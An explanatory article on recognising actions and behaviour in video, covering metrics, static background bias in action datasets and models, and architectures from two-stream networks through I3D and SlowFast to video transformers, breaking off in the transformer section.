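# Recognising behaviour in video: how it differs from recognising images, and how well machines detect actions and anomalous activity

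## How does recognising behaviour differ from recognising an image?

Behaviour recognition is the branch of computer vision that works out from video what people are doing. Its tasks range from narrow ones, such as telling a tennis serve from a golf swing, to much looser ones, such as alerting a guard when something unusual happens on a station platform. Most of its methods grew out of image recognition, and the two fields still share many techniques. The difference is that an image classifier uses what is visible at one instant, while recognising what a person is doing often depends on what changes from one instant to the next.

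### From pixels to a label

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed set of categories, according to a Seoul National University course note. A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. In a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2025) uses a 32 × 32-pixel picture of a cat. The classifier turns the picture's 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one for each category.

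The simplest classifier scores each category by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel numbers by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant. Each category has its own weights, so ten categories take 30,720 weights. The full calculation is f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel numbers, W the table of weights and b the ten constants. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Modern classifiers put many layers of calculation between the pixels and the scores. These layers produce features, which are lists of numbers that represent things like edges and textures and, in later layers, fur or wheels. The last layer scores the categories from the features instead of the raw pixels.

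Developers fit the weights to labelled examples rather than setting them by hand, because writing explicit rules for every category and every kind of lighting would take an enormous amount of work, and the rules would still fail on new pictures. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of notes on a Stanford course, lays out the three steps they follow: collect labelled examples, fit the weights to some of them (the training set), and check the result on the rest (the test set). With 10,000 labelled pictures, a developer might train on 8,000 and test on 2,000. The two sets are kept separate because a large model can more or less memorise its training set, and a score on memorised pictures reveals little about how the model will do on new ones.

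### A video is a stack of frames, in order

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a video as an ordered sequence of frames. The order and duration of the frames are evidence about motion. Wu and colleagues also describe video as partial and lossy. A camera records only what is in view, and low resolution and compression remove detail, so two different situations can produce footage that looks the same.

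Video also contains far more data than a single image. Ten seconds at 30 frames per second (fps) is 300 frames, or 921,600 numbers even if each frame is as small as Krishna's cat picture. Many models therefore receive only a sample of the frames, at a lower rate than the camera records them. If a model receives 1 fps, a door that slams in half a second can be open in one frame and shut in the next, with no frame showing the movement.

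The order of frames can determine which action a video shows. Suppose four frames of a hallway show a door at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Played in that order, they show someone opening the door, and played backwards, they show someone closing it. Both clips contain the same four pictures, so any method that ignores order must give them the same label. For example, a model that averages the door's angle over the clip gets 45 degrees either way. The change in angle from each frame to the next distinguishes the clips, because it is +30 degrees when the door opens and −30 degrees when it closes.

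Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, call such pairs chiral, meaning that the two actions are roughly mirror images of each other in time. Their other pairs include folding and unfolding paper, and climbing up and down a ladder. The mirroring is only rough in real footage because a person closing a door does not usually repeat the movements of opening it exactly in reverse. A last frame with the door shut is also a fairly good hint that someone closed it. For many other actions, one frame is enough. Seeing a swimming pool, for example, is usually enough to identify swimming. Researchers say a model has a static bias when it relies on such static cues for actions it should identify by movement.

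### The parts of a video model

Three terms come up whenever researchers describe or test these systems.

An encoder is the part of a model that turns frames or clips into features, which later parts use to compute an answer. Some encoders process each frame separately, as an image model would. Others process a whole clip at once, so their features can reflect movement directly.

Frozen evaluation tests an encoder by leaving its weights unchanged and training only a small classifier on its features, so the score depends mostly on the quality of the features. Bagad and Zisserman use a linear classifier (Wx + b). *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a video encoder, uses a somewhat larger classifier made of four transformer blocks (layers that weigh the features against one another).

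A multimodal language model takes images or video as input, as well as text, and answers in text. Wu and colleagues describe a common design in which an encoder produces features from the frames and a connector converts them into the same numerical form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then generates its answer from the converted features and the user's question.

### Five tasks on one recording

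*A Review of Human Activity Recognition Methods* divides the subject into identifying an action and locating it in the video. Researchers have since split these two problems into several tasks that require quite different things of a model.

In *action recognition*, someone has already trimmed the recording to a short clip around a single action, and the model picks a label for the clip, such as "pouring coffee", from a fixed list. This is the video task closest to image classification, because the model scores each label on the list and doesn't have to search a longer recording for the action.

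*Temporal action detection* takes the whole untrimmed ten-minute video and outputs a label with a start and end time, for example "pouring coffee, 2:14 to 2:21". Its training data takes more work to produce, because a person has to mark both times by hand, and it isn't always obvious when pouring begins. Video grounding is a similar task that replaces the list of labels with a sentence. The model gets a description in ordinary language and returns the matching stretch of video (*ActivityForensics*, 2026).

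Neither output shows who performed the action. If three people stand at the counter, "pouring coffee" is true of only one of them. *Spatio-temporal detection* attaches each action to a box around the person who performs it, so the output might be "person on the left, pouring; person at the till, paying". The AVA dataset, catalogued in *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers short actions of this sort in scenes with many people.

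*Action anticipation* means predicting an action before it starts. *Human Action Anticipation* (Lai, Toyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. A model receives the first t frames of a video with T frames and must predict the next action that starts after frame t. In some versions, the model must also predict when the action will start and how long it will last. If a customer at the till reaches into a coat pocket, the likely next action is paying, but the customer might instead take out a phone and make a call. Some errors are unavoidable however good the model is, because the frames so far are compatible with both actions.

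*Video anomaly detection* may not use a list of actions at all. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of the task as finding activity that departs from the expected pattern, such as a vehicle driving against traffic or a person entering a restricted area. In the café, it might be a customer climbing over the counter. The detector typically gives every frame a score, higher for stranger frames, and need not name the event. *ActivityForensics* describes the task more narrowly, as identifying abnormal events such as fighting or explosions. An action recogniser with a short list of such events could do this, but a detector of departures from the pattern needs some notion of what is normal in a given place, because what counts as anomalous or suspicious varies between places.

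### Action, activity and behaviour

The tasks also differ in how much interpretation of a movement they require, and three terms distinguish the levels. An action is a short movement with a simple purpose, such as kicking a ball. An activity is a longer sequence of actions, such as playing football. Behaviour is what someone does, interpreted in context. The football examples come from *A Novice Guide towards Human Motion Analysis and Understanding* (2015).

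A man walks along a row of parked cars and bends to look through each window. His actions are walking, stooping and looking, and the activity is a search. His behaviour could be that of a thief or of someone who has forgotten which car he rented, and the footage may not contain the facts needed to tell which. An annotator can check "stooping" against the video, but "looking for something to steal" is an inference about the man's purpose, and two careful annotators could disagree about it even after watching the clip many times.

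Published work uses "action", "activity" and "behaviour" inconsistently. Dhekane and Plötz (2024), in *Transfer Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, describe an older scheme by the researcher Aaron Bobick that puts movements at the bottom, activities above them and actions at the top. Most later authors place actions below activities or treat the two words as synonyms. Another scheme in the same survey reserves "behaviour" for sequences of actions that express an emotional state. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) starts with chewing, then moves up to picking up food, and then to eating as shaped by context and meaning. It calls this top level "activity", although it is closer to behaviour in the sense above. The list of labels and the length of the clips are therefore a better guide to what a system does than a claim that it recognises behaviour.

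### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If a test set holds 200 clips and a model picks the correct action for 150, its accuracy is 75%. Whether that is impressive depends on the list of actions it chooses from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if the only choices were opening and closing a door, but only 0.25% of the time with 400 equally common actions.

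Accuracy is a poor measure when the thing of interest is rare, as Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out for anomalies in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection*. If a test set contains 1,000 clips from a shop and 10 of them show a theft, a detector that never raises an alarm is right about the other 990 and scores 99%. A detector that raises 20 alarms, 8 of them on real thefts, misses 2 thefts and gives 12 false alarms. It is right about 986 clips, so its accuracy is 98.6%, lower than that of the detector that catches no thefts.

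Precision and recall do better here:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right. The second detector has 8 correct alarms out of 20, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm. The same detector catches 8 thefts out of 10, or 80%.

Both numbers depend on what the evaluator counts. In the shop example the unit is a clip, but it could be a frame or a whole event. If it is an event, the evaluator must also decide how closely an alarm has to match it. A common rule divides the time the alarm and the event share by the total time they cover together. If a theft lasts from second 10 to second 16 and the alarm from second 12 to second 18, they share 4 seconds and together cover 8, which gives 0.5. This is a hit if the rule requires at least 0.5, but both a false alarm and a missed theft if it requires 0.7.

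Anomaly detectors usually produce scores, and the number of alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Frame-level AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, write it as Pr(s⁺ > s⁻), the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous frame has a higher score than a randomly drawn normal one. Suppose two anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The anomalous frame has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

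AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of anomalous frames that score above a threshold against the share of normal frames that do, as the threshold falls from high to low. In the example, the curve rises to 1/2 when the threshold passes 0.9, stays level until a third of the normal frames are above the threshold, then rises to 1 and stays there. The area under it is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1 × 2/3) = 5/6 again.

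Because AUC depends only on the ranking, dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. An alarm still needs a threshold, and its value changes the results for the same five frames. A threshold of 0.5 gives two alarms, one of them correct, so precision and recall are both 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 gives three alarms, two of them correct, so recall rises to 100% and precision to 67%. The AUC is 0.83 at both thresholds.

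## Why do models that classify images well misread actions?

The easiest way to get an action label from an image model is to run it on each frame of a clip and average the results. This works well for swimming but badly for opening a door, partly because averaging discards the order of the frames. The other cause is training. Models can often label the clips in video datasets correctly without using movement, and photographs contain very little information about movement.

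### Averaging removes the order

Suppose an encoder turns the T frames of a clip into features f₁, f₂, …, f_T. Their average is (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T)/T. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so every reordering of the frames gives the same average.

For example, three frames of a door might have the features (1, 0) when it is shut, (0.5, 0.5) when it is half open and (0, 1) when it is fully open. The average for the opening door is ((1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3) = (0.5, 0.5). The closing door has the same features in reverse order, so its average is the same. A door that stays half open also has an average of (0.5, 0.5). A classifier that receives only the average must give all three clips the same label, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on. Averaging the frames' label scores instead of their features fails for the same reason.

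Keeping the features side by side solves this particular problem. The opening door becomes (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1) and the closing door becomes (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Subtracting the second number from the sixth gives +1 for the opening door, −1 for the closing door and 0 for the door that stays still. Even a linear classifier can do that subtraction.

Averaging loses more than order, though. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of pooling the features of a video encoder, V-JEPA: plain averaging, and a small trained layer that weights some features more than others. With the trained layer, accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher on Something-Something v2, a test of motion, but also 17 points higher on Kinetics-400, where appearance is often enough. Averaging probably does worse on Kinetics-400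 because it dilutes the few parts of the picture that matter; loss of order can't explain much of that gap.

### Scenery often gives the answer away

A model that receives the frames in order may still not learn to use the order, because it is trained only to produce correct labels. If nearly every swimming clip shows a pool, and hardly any other clip does, a model can identify swimming clips almost perfectly by detecting pools, and learning what a stroke looks like adds little. The test set normally comes from the same source and has the same pools in it, so a high test score doesn't reveal the problem.

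Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, measured how strong this effect can be, using images of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background colour but let a small share of the training images break this rule. When 1 training image in 1,000 broke it, the network scored 10.4% on test images with random colours, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With 3 exceptions in 1,000 it scored 33.4%, with 5 it scored 72.1%, and with 10 it scored 89.1%. On test images that followed the colour rule as closely as the training images did, it scored 100% every time. A few exceptions can therefore make a large difference, but someone has to collect them, and videos of actions in unusual settings, such as football beside a swimming pool, are uncommon.

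Real action datasets contain many clues to the action besides the people performing it. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, used Kinetics-400, which has 400 actions and about 240,000 training clips. Their model was a 3D convolutional network, whose filters span several frames as well as an area of the picture. Trained and tested on ordinary clips, it scored 74.5%. The same network still scored 38.7% when they put a grey box over every person they could detect in the test clips, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

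A second copy of the model, trained only on the masked clips, scored 65.7% on ordinary clips even though it had never been shown a person during training. This score reflects the dataset more than the model, because most of Kinetics can be solved from scenes and objects alone. Accuracy on some actions even rose without the people, from 68.1% to 76.6% for "driving tractor" and from 62% to 72% for "long jump".

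Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tried the opposite, keeping the person and taking away the setting. They collected 713 YouTube clips in which people mime 50 of the Kinetics actions, and the network's accuracy on these was 8.6%. It labelled a clip of footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl as "shooting goal", and one of someone playing an imaginary piano on a covered table as a back massage. The best method they tried classified features from a body-pose estimator and reached 14.2%.

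These scores probably overstate the effect of static bias. Mimes exaggerate, and several Kinetics labels differ only in which food someone is eating, but the mimed videos show no food. Training the pose method on just the 50 mimed actions raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 25.1%. A comparison by Bahng and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties. On ten of the mimed actions, a 3D network, which can combine frames, scored 18.9% after ordinary training, half a point more than the 18.4% scored by a similar network that processes one frame at a time.

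### Changing the dataset

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, left the clips alone and changed which ones went into the dataset. They first defined the static bias of a dataset as

B = 1 − R/H

H is the uncertainty about a clip's label before anyone sees the clip (the label's entropy). R is the average uncertainty that remains after the best linear classifier has used the features of single frames (the classifier's cross-entropy loss). With two equally common labels, H is 1 bit. If R is 0.25 bits, B is 0.75. If the frames don't help, R equals H and B is 0.

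REPAIR gives every clip a weight, then alternates between fitting the classifier to the weighted clips and adjusting the weights, raising them for clips the classifier gets wrong and lowering them for those it gets right. Billiards clips ended up with low weights because the tables are easy to spot, while clips of people pushing each other got high ones. Li and Vasconcelos then kept the 75%, 50% or 25% of clips with the highest weights, and compared each subset with a random one of the same size.

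They trained and tested three models this way. On average over three datasets, a network that averages predictions from separate frames was 19.8 points less accurate on the REPAIR subsets than on the random ones. The drop was 13.6 points for a model that combines differences between nearby frames and 11.6 for I3D, a 3D convolutional network. On one dataset, UCF101, the frame-averaging network was more accurate than the frame-difference model on the full data but less accurate on the smaller REPAIR subsets, so a dataset's static cues can determine which model looks better.

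This result is partly due to how the hard clips were chosen. The classifier that picks them out uses the same kind of network, with the same image training, as the frame-averaging model, so the clips were bound to be hard for that model in particular. A second experiment is less open to this objection. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on 12 Kinetics actions and tested it on clips of the same actions from HMDB51, a dataset drawn from films and other sources. Mean average precision, which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds, rose from 61.5% with the full training data to between 63.1% and 63.5% with the REPAIR subsets. The gain was small, but the models trained on the subsets used less data.

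### What researchers have found since

The static-bias experiments described so far date from 2019 and 2020. Researchers now mostly use transformers and multimodal language models, which also have a static bias.

In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) tested TimeSformer, a video transformer, on 32 Kinetics actions. Earlier researchers had judged movement over time to be crucial to these actions, after comparing how well viewers did with ordered and shuffled frames. TimeSformer was right 80.9% of the time on the original clips, and still about 62% of the time when the people were painted out. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested clips that place a person from one action on the background of another. TimeSformer identified the person's action in only 9.6% of these and gave the background's action much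 more often.

One remedy trains two streams side by side. The first can't use the order of frames, because it averages features over them or receives clips that are shuffled or made of one repeated frame. The second receives the clip with its frames in order. A penalty on statistical dependence between the two sets of features pushes the second stream towards information the first lacks. Some versions add a penalty that discourages the second stream from encoding the type of scene.

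The version that reduced background reliance most lowered the share of accuracy that remains when no people are visible from 77% to 66.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary clips from 80.9% to 73.9%. On the full UCF101 dataset, the same version lowered that share from 69.2% to 60.9%, while accuracy on ordinary clips barely changed (91.8% to 91.6%). Separating static from dynamic information therefore reduces background reliance somewhat, but most of the accuracy still doesn't depend on seeing people.

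Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, ran the swapped-background test on a wider range of models. Each question had five possible answers, including the person's action and the action that belonged to the background:

- SigLIP2, an image-text model that received only the middle frame, chose the person's action 25.5% of the time and the background's 58.9% of the time.
- Slow-Only, a video classifier, chose them 35.8% and 55.4% of the time.
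- InternVL3-78B, a multimodal language model from 2025, chose them 45.7% and 48.4% of the time.

Giving InternVL3 more frames raised its accuracy and reduced its background errors. Using a larger version of the model also raised accuracy but hardly changed the background errors. This would be expected if the errors came from too little evidence about movement rather than too small a model. Changing the prompt also helped GPT-4o mini. An instruction to consider only the person cut its background errors by 4.75 points, and an automated search for better prompts cut them by up to 9.85 points.

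The effect is much stronger for some backgrounds than for others. When CLIP, another image-text model, chose among all 400 Kinetics labels, it labelled 89% of the clips with a weather-studio background "presenting weather forecast", whatever the person was doing. Backgrounds from ballet and clarinet clips never caused this kind of error. People play the clarinet in many places, so those backgrounds don't indicate a particular action.

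Pasted clips look unnatural, which might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to static bias. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, used animation instead. They used motion capture to record actors miming, applied the movements to a computer-generated figure, and made 86 mimes that they could place on any background. The best of six multimodal models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 52.3% on four-choice questions with a blank background. A matching background, such as a basketball court for a basketball shot, raised this to 68.6%, and a misleading one lowered it to 37.2%. People scored between 98.5% and 99.6% in all three conditions.

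Those six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how well the best models perform now. But *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026), which tested five action recognisers on computer-generated clips, also found an effect of background. An autumn park consistently pushed predictions towards a few actions, such as golf, regardless of how the figure moved.

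### Photographs contain little about movement

An encoder trained only on photographs learns features that distinguish a cup from a bowl. Whether someone is lifting the cup or putting it down does not affect the label, so the encoder is not trained to represent that difference. This gap would exist even if static cues were useless in every video dataset.

A single photograph usually doesn't show how things are moving or what forces are acting on them. If a ball is 10 cm from the edge of a table in one frame and 16 cm from it in the next, and the camera records 30 frames per second, the ball is moving away from the edge at 1.8 metres per second. Either frame alone is compatible with any speed in either direction. Force is even harder to infer, because it shows up in how motion changes, for example in whether a box slides or tips over when pushed. Blur and posture provide some hints, but an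 image encoder isn't specifically trained to use them.

The encoder may still record where the ball is in each frame. If so, a later part of the model could work out the motion by comparing frames, and the encoder would be less of an obstacle than it seems.

### Image and video encoders on the same tests

Frozen evaluation gives the most direct comparison. ImageNet tests whether features identify objects in photographs. Something-Something v2 contains short clips of people handling everyday objects, and its labels describe the action, such as covering or uncovering something, regardless of the object.

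Bardes and colleagues compared V-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, with three large image encoders. On Something-Something v2, V-JEPA scored 72.2%, while the best image encoder, DINOv2, scored 50.6%. DINOv2 did better on ImageNet, scoring 86.2% to V-JEPA's 77.4%.

*V-JEPA 2* extends the comparison to newer encoders and six tests. Something-Something v2 (SSv2), Diving-48 (types of dive) and Jester (hand gestures) depend on motion, while Kinetics-400, COIN (instructional videos) and ImageNet depend mostly on appearance. Scores are percentage accuracy.

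| Encoder | Type | Parameters | SSv2 | Diving-48 | Jester | Kinetics-400 | COIN | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | image | 1.1B | 50.7 | 82.5 | 93.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 81.1 |
| Perception Encoder | image | 1.9B | 55.4 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 82.3 |
| SigLIP2 | image | 1.2B | 49.9 | 75.3 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| V-JEPA | video | 600M | 74.3 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
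| InternVideo2 | video | 1B | 69.7 | 86.4 | 97.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| V-JEPA 2, large | video | 300M | 73.7 | 89.0 | 97.6 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | video | 600M | 74.0 | 89.8 | 97.7 | 85.3 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | video | 1B | 75.3 | 90.1 | 97.7 | 86.6 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant, higher resolution | video | 1B | 77.3 | 90.2 | 97.8 | 87.3 | 91.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |

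Every video encoder beats every image encoder on all three motion tests. The margin is much larger on Something-Something v2 than on the other two, so quoting that test alone makes image encoders look worse at motion than they are. The image encoders lead on ImageNet, but the best V-JEPA 2 model is only 1 to 3 points behind.

Differences in training data complicate the comparison, as *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges. One that bears directly on the main result is that V-JEPA 2's training data included 168,000 unlabelled videos from Something-Something v2. *Inside-JEPA* (2026) points out that this is about the size of that dataset's whole training set. Bardes and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much this matters. A smaller V-JEPA model scored 67.4% with such videos in its training data and 63.2% without them, a difference of about 4 points. The lower score is still well above DINOv2's 50.6%.

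In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) trained a video encoder and a version of DINOv2 on the same videos with the same amount of computation, but used only single frames for DINOv2. The video encoder was nearly as accurate as DINOv2 on appearance and nearly twice as accurate on motion. I think this is the best evidence that the improvement comes from learning from clips and not just from different pictures.

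The size of the gap also depends on the classifier added to the features. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a newer image encoder, includes its own test on Something-Something v2. There DINOv2 scored 68.4% instead of 50.7%, DINOv3 scored 70.8%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 75.4%, so V-JEPA 2's lead over DINOv2 was 7 points instead of about 25. Both papers describe a four-layer classifier over features from separate frames, so the discrepancy presumably comes from smaller choices in the set-up.

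*Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that adding a trained module that combines frames over time to a frozen DINOv3 image encoder gave about 67% on Something-Something v2. RVM, a frozen encoder trained on video, scored 46.9%, so training on video does not guarantee good motion features. Image features apparently record much of what a model needs, such as the positions and shapes of objects. They mainly lack a comparison between frames, which a fairly small trained module can supply, though the best video encoders still score higher.

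### When static cues are good evidence

A pool is evidence of swimming, so it is reasonable, within limits, for a model to use it. Li and Vasconcelos write that bias isn't bad in itself, and for some labels the object is part of the action, since cutting a pineapple requires one.

Ignoring the setting also lowers accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave a video classifier only the cut-out people, its accuracy on 50 Kinetics actions fell from 49.9% to 23.5%, while its background errors on swapped clips fell from 23.4% to 2.1%. Giving it both the original clip and the cut-out people raised accuracy on ordinary clips to 52.2%, but only reduced background errors to 20.4%.

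A model that relies on a static cue becomes less accurate when the cue and the action go together less often in use than they did in training. Suppose 95 of every 100 poolside clips in the training data show swimming. A model that labels every poolside clip as swimming will be right 95% of the time on that data. At a pool where people mostly sit, talk and play ball, and only 40 of every 100 clips show swimming, it will be right 40% of the time. A model that recognises the swimming stroke wouldn't have this problem.

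The setting doesn't help a model distinguish actions that happen in the same place, since a door is equally visible whether someone is opening or closing it. It also misleads the model when someone does a familiar thing in an unusual place. A shop counter suggests paying, which is usually correct, but it suggests paying just as strongly when a customer is climbing over it. Such clips are rare in training data, so a model can do badly on them and still have an excellent average score.

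## How do dedicated video models capture motion?

A model has to compare frames to tell an opening door from a closing one. The earliest successful designs measured the movement first and gave the measurements to a network. Later networks make the comparison themselves, and many now learn how from unlabelled video.

### Optical flow and two-stream networks

Optical flow is a map of how far and in which direction each point in a frame moves by the next frame. If a fingertip is at pixel (100, 80) in one frame and at (104, 78) in the next, the flow at (100, 80) is (4, −2). Algorithms estimate flow by assuming that a point keeps about the same brightness as it moves and that neighbouring points move similarly. Playing a clip backwards roughly reverses the signs of the flow, so opening a door and closing it produce different flow.

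*Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a system with a separate network for optical flow. One stream is an ordinary image classifier that receives a single frame. The other receives ten consecutive flow maps, each split into a horizontal and a vertical part, which makes 20 image-like layers. Each stream scores the actions, and the system combines the scores.

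On UCF101, a flow network trained from scratch scored 81.0%. A network trained from scratch on stacks of 11 ordinary frames scored 56.4%, not much better than the 52.3% of a single-frame network. The stacked frames contain the same movement, but about 9,500 training clips weren't enough for the network to learn to extract it. Combining the flow stream with an image stream pretrained on ImageNet raised accuracy to up to 87.0%.

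Relying on flow alone also causes mistakes. The flow stream confused hammering with brushing teeth because in both a hand moves repeatedly up and down. Camera movement is another problem because it makes the whole scene appear to move. A crude correction, subtracting the average flow from each map, raised accuracy from 79.9% to 81.0%.

The main drawback of optical flow was the computation it required. Simonyan and Zisserman needed 0.06 seconds on a graphics processor to calculate the flow between each pair of frames, so one second of video at 25 fps took 1.5 seconds to process before recognition could start. They therefore calculated the flow in advance, and for UCF101 it took up 1.5 terabytes before compression.

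The network combines the two streams only at their final scores, so neither stream can learn a feature that represents a particular object moving in a particular way. In *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018) generated pictures of what two-stream networks respond to and found that connecting the streams earlier produces features that combine appearance and motion.

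### Filters that span several frames

An image network slides small filters across a picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. In three-dimensional (3D) convolution, the filter also covers several consecutive frames. For example, a filter might cover one pixel in three frames, with weights −1, 0 and +1. If the pixel's brightness goes from 10 to 20 to 30, the result is +20. If it goes from 30 to 20 to 10, the result is −20, and if it doesn't change, the result is 0. The network learns weights like these during training, so it doesn't need a separate flow algorithm.

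The extra dimension adds a lot of weights. A 7 × 7 filter has 49 weights per input layer, and a 7 × 7 × 7 filter has 343. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) tested an early kind of 3D network with 79 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a two-stream network. The 3D network also had to start from random weights, because ImageNet networks have two-dimensional filters. It scored 56.1% on Kinetics-400, below the 62.2% of an image network that averaged its predictions over 25 frames.

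I3D solves both problems by "inflating" an image network into a video network. Each N × N filter becomes an N × N × N filter containing N copies of the original weights, all divided by N. The division ensures that a video made by repeating one photograph gives the same result as the photograph. If the original filter gives 12 and N is 3, each copy contributes 4, and the total is still 12.

Before training on video, an inflated filter only averages neighbouring frames, so it cannot detect their order, just like the averaging methods described earlier. To detect order, its copies of the image filter must come to differ from one another through training. The first-layer filters that Carreira and Zisserman inspected after training on Kinetics did vary a lot over time.

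I3D scored 71.1% on Kinetics with ordinary frames, or 68.4% if it started from random weights. Adding a second I3D network that received optical flow raised the score to 74.2%, so flow was still useful alongside 3D filters. Carreira and Zisserman suggest that flow algorithms have an advantage because they refine their estimates over many passes, while the network makes only one.

### Two frame rates

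A waving hand remains a hand, but its position may change completely in half a second. A network can therefore check what things are less often than how they move. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) presents a 3D network with two pathways based on this principle.

In a typical version, the Slow pathway receives every 16th frame, or about 2 frames per second of a 30 fps video. The Fast pathway receives every second frame, or 15 per second. A 64-frame clip gives the Slow pathway 4 frames and the Fast pathway 32. The Fast pathway computes an eighth as many features at each position, so it accounts for about 20% of the total computation. Connections at several depths pass its features to the Slow pathway.

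On Kinetics-400, the Slow pathway alone reached 72.6% accuracy, the Fast pathway alone 51.7%, and the connected network 75.6%. Joining the pathways only at the end gave 73.5%, so most of the gain over the Slow pathway alone depended on the earlier connections. Removing colour from the Fast pathway's frames lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, which is consistent with that pathway mainly contributing information about movement.

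The gain was larger on AVA, which requires a label for each person in the scene. The Fast pathway raised mean average precision there from 19.0 to 24.2. Clapping improved by 27.7 points and running by 18.8, while lying down or sleeping got 0.2 points worse. Swimming improved by 27.4 points, which is surprising because the action can so often be recognised from the pool. Perhaps the scenery is less useful when the model must decide which of several people are swimming.

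### Where the gains came from

By 2020, researchers had published many convolutional designs, each with a higher score than the last, but it was hard to tell how much of the progress came from better handling of motion. In *Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition*, Chen, Panda and colleagues (2020) examined 37 papers and found that about 70% compared designs built on different image networks, and about 80% compared designs given different numbers of frames.

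They then trained about 300 models themselves under common conditions. Their comparison of two- and three-dimensional networks needs careful interpretation, because most "2D" networks also exchange information between frames. TAM, for example, applies two-dimensional filters to each frame and a small separate filter over time. How a network combined frames made little difference on either Kinetics or Something-Something v2. When TAM and I3D used the same image network, I3D scored 76.6% on Kinetics and TAM 76.2%, while on Something-Something v2 TAM scored 63.8% and I3D 62.8%.

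Combining information across frames greatly improved scores on a reduced version of Something-Something v2, but not on a reduced version of Kinetics. On Something-Something v2, an 8-frame network with no exchange between frames scored 33.1%, compared with 56.4% for I3D and 59.7% for TAM. On Kinetics, the network with no exchange scored 70.4%, slightly higher than I3D at 68.1% and TAM at 68.8%.

I3D also proved better than its reputation. Replacing its image network with a newer one added 4.0 points on Kinetics. Removing the layers that merge neighbouring frames to save computation added another 1.1, which brought it level with SlowFast. On Something-Something v2, removing those layers added 6 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that accuracy had improved mainly because of stronger image networks, while the newer designs had mainly improved efficiency. SlowFast needed about 66 billion operations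 for each view of a clip, and I3D needed 335 billion. SlowFast's advantage shrank when I3D received frames spread evenly over the video, because I3D then needed fewer views.

These results describe convolutional networks up to 2020. Transformers, which soon replaced them in much of the field, combine frames differently.

### Video transformers

A convolutional filter covers only a few frames, so a network can relate distant moments only by stacking many layers. A transformer can compare them directly. Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, introduced TimeSformer, the model that Kobayashi and colleagues later tested for static bias. It works in four steps:

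1. Cut each frame into patches. A 224 × 224-pixel frame gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Convert each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers, and add further numbers that encode the patch's place in the frame and in time.
3. From each token, compute a query q, a key k and a value v, each of which is also a list of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key is q·k/√D, where D is the length of the lists.
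4. Convert the matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and use them to form a weighted sum of the values. This sum updates the token.

Steps 3 and 4 are called attention, and the model repeats them in every block. They let a patch that shows a door handle use information from patches that show the handle at other times.

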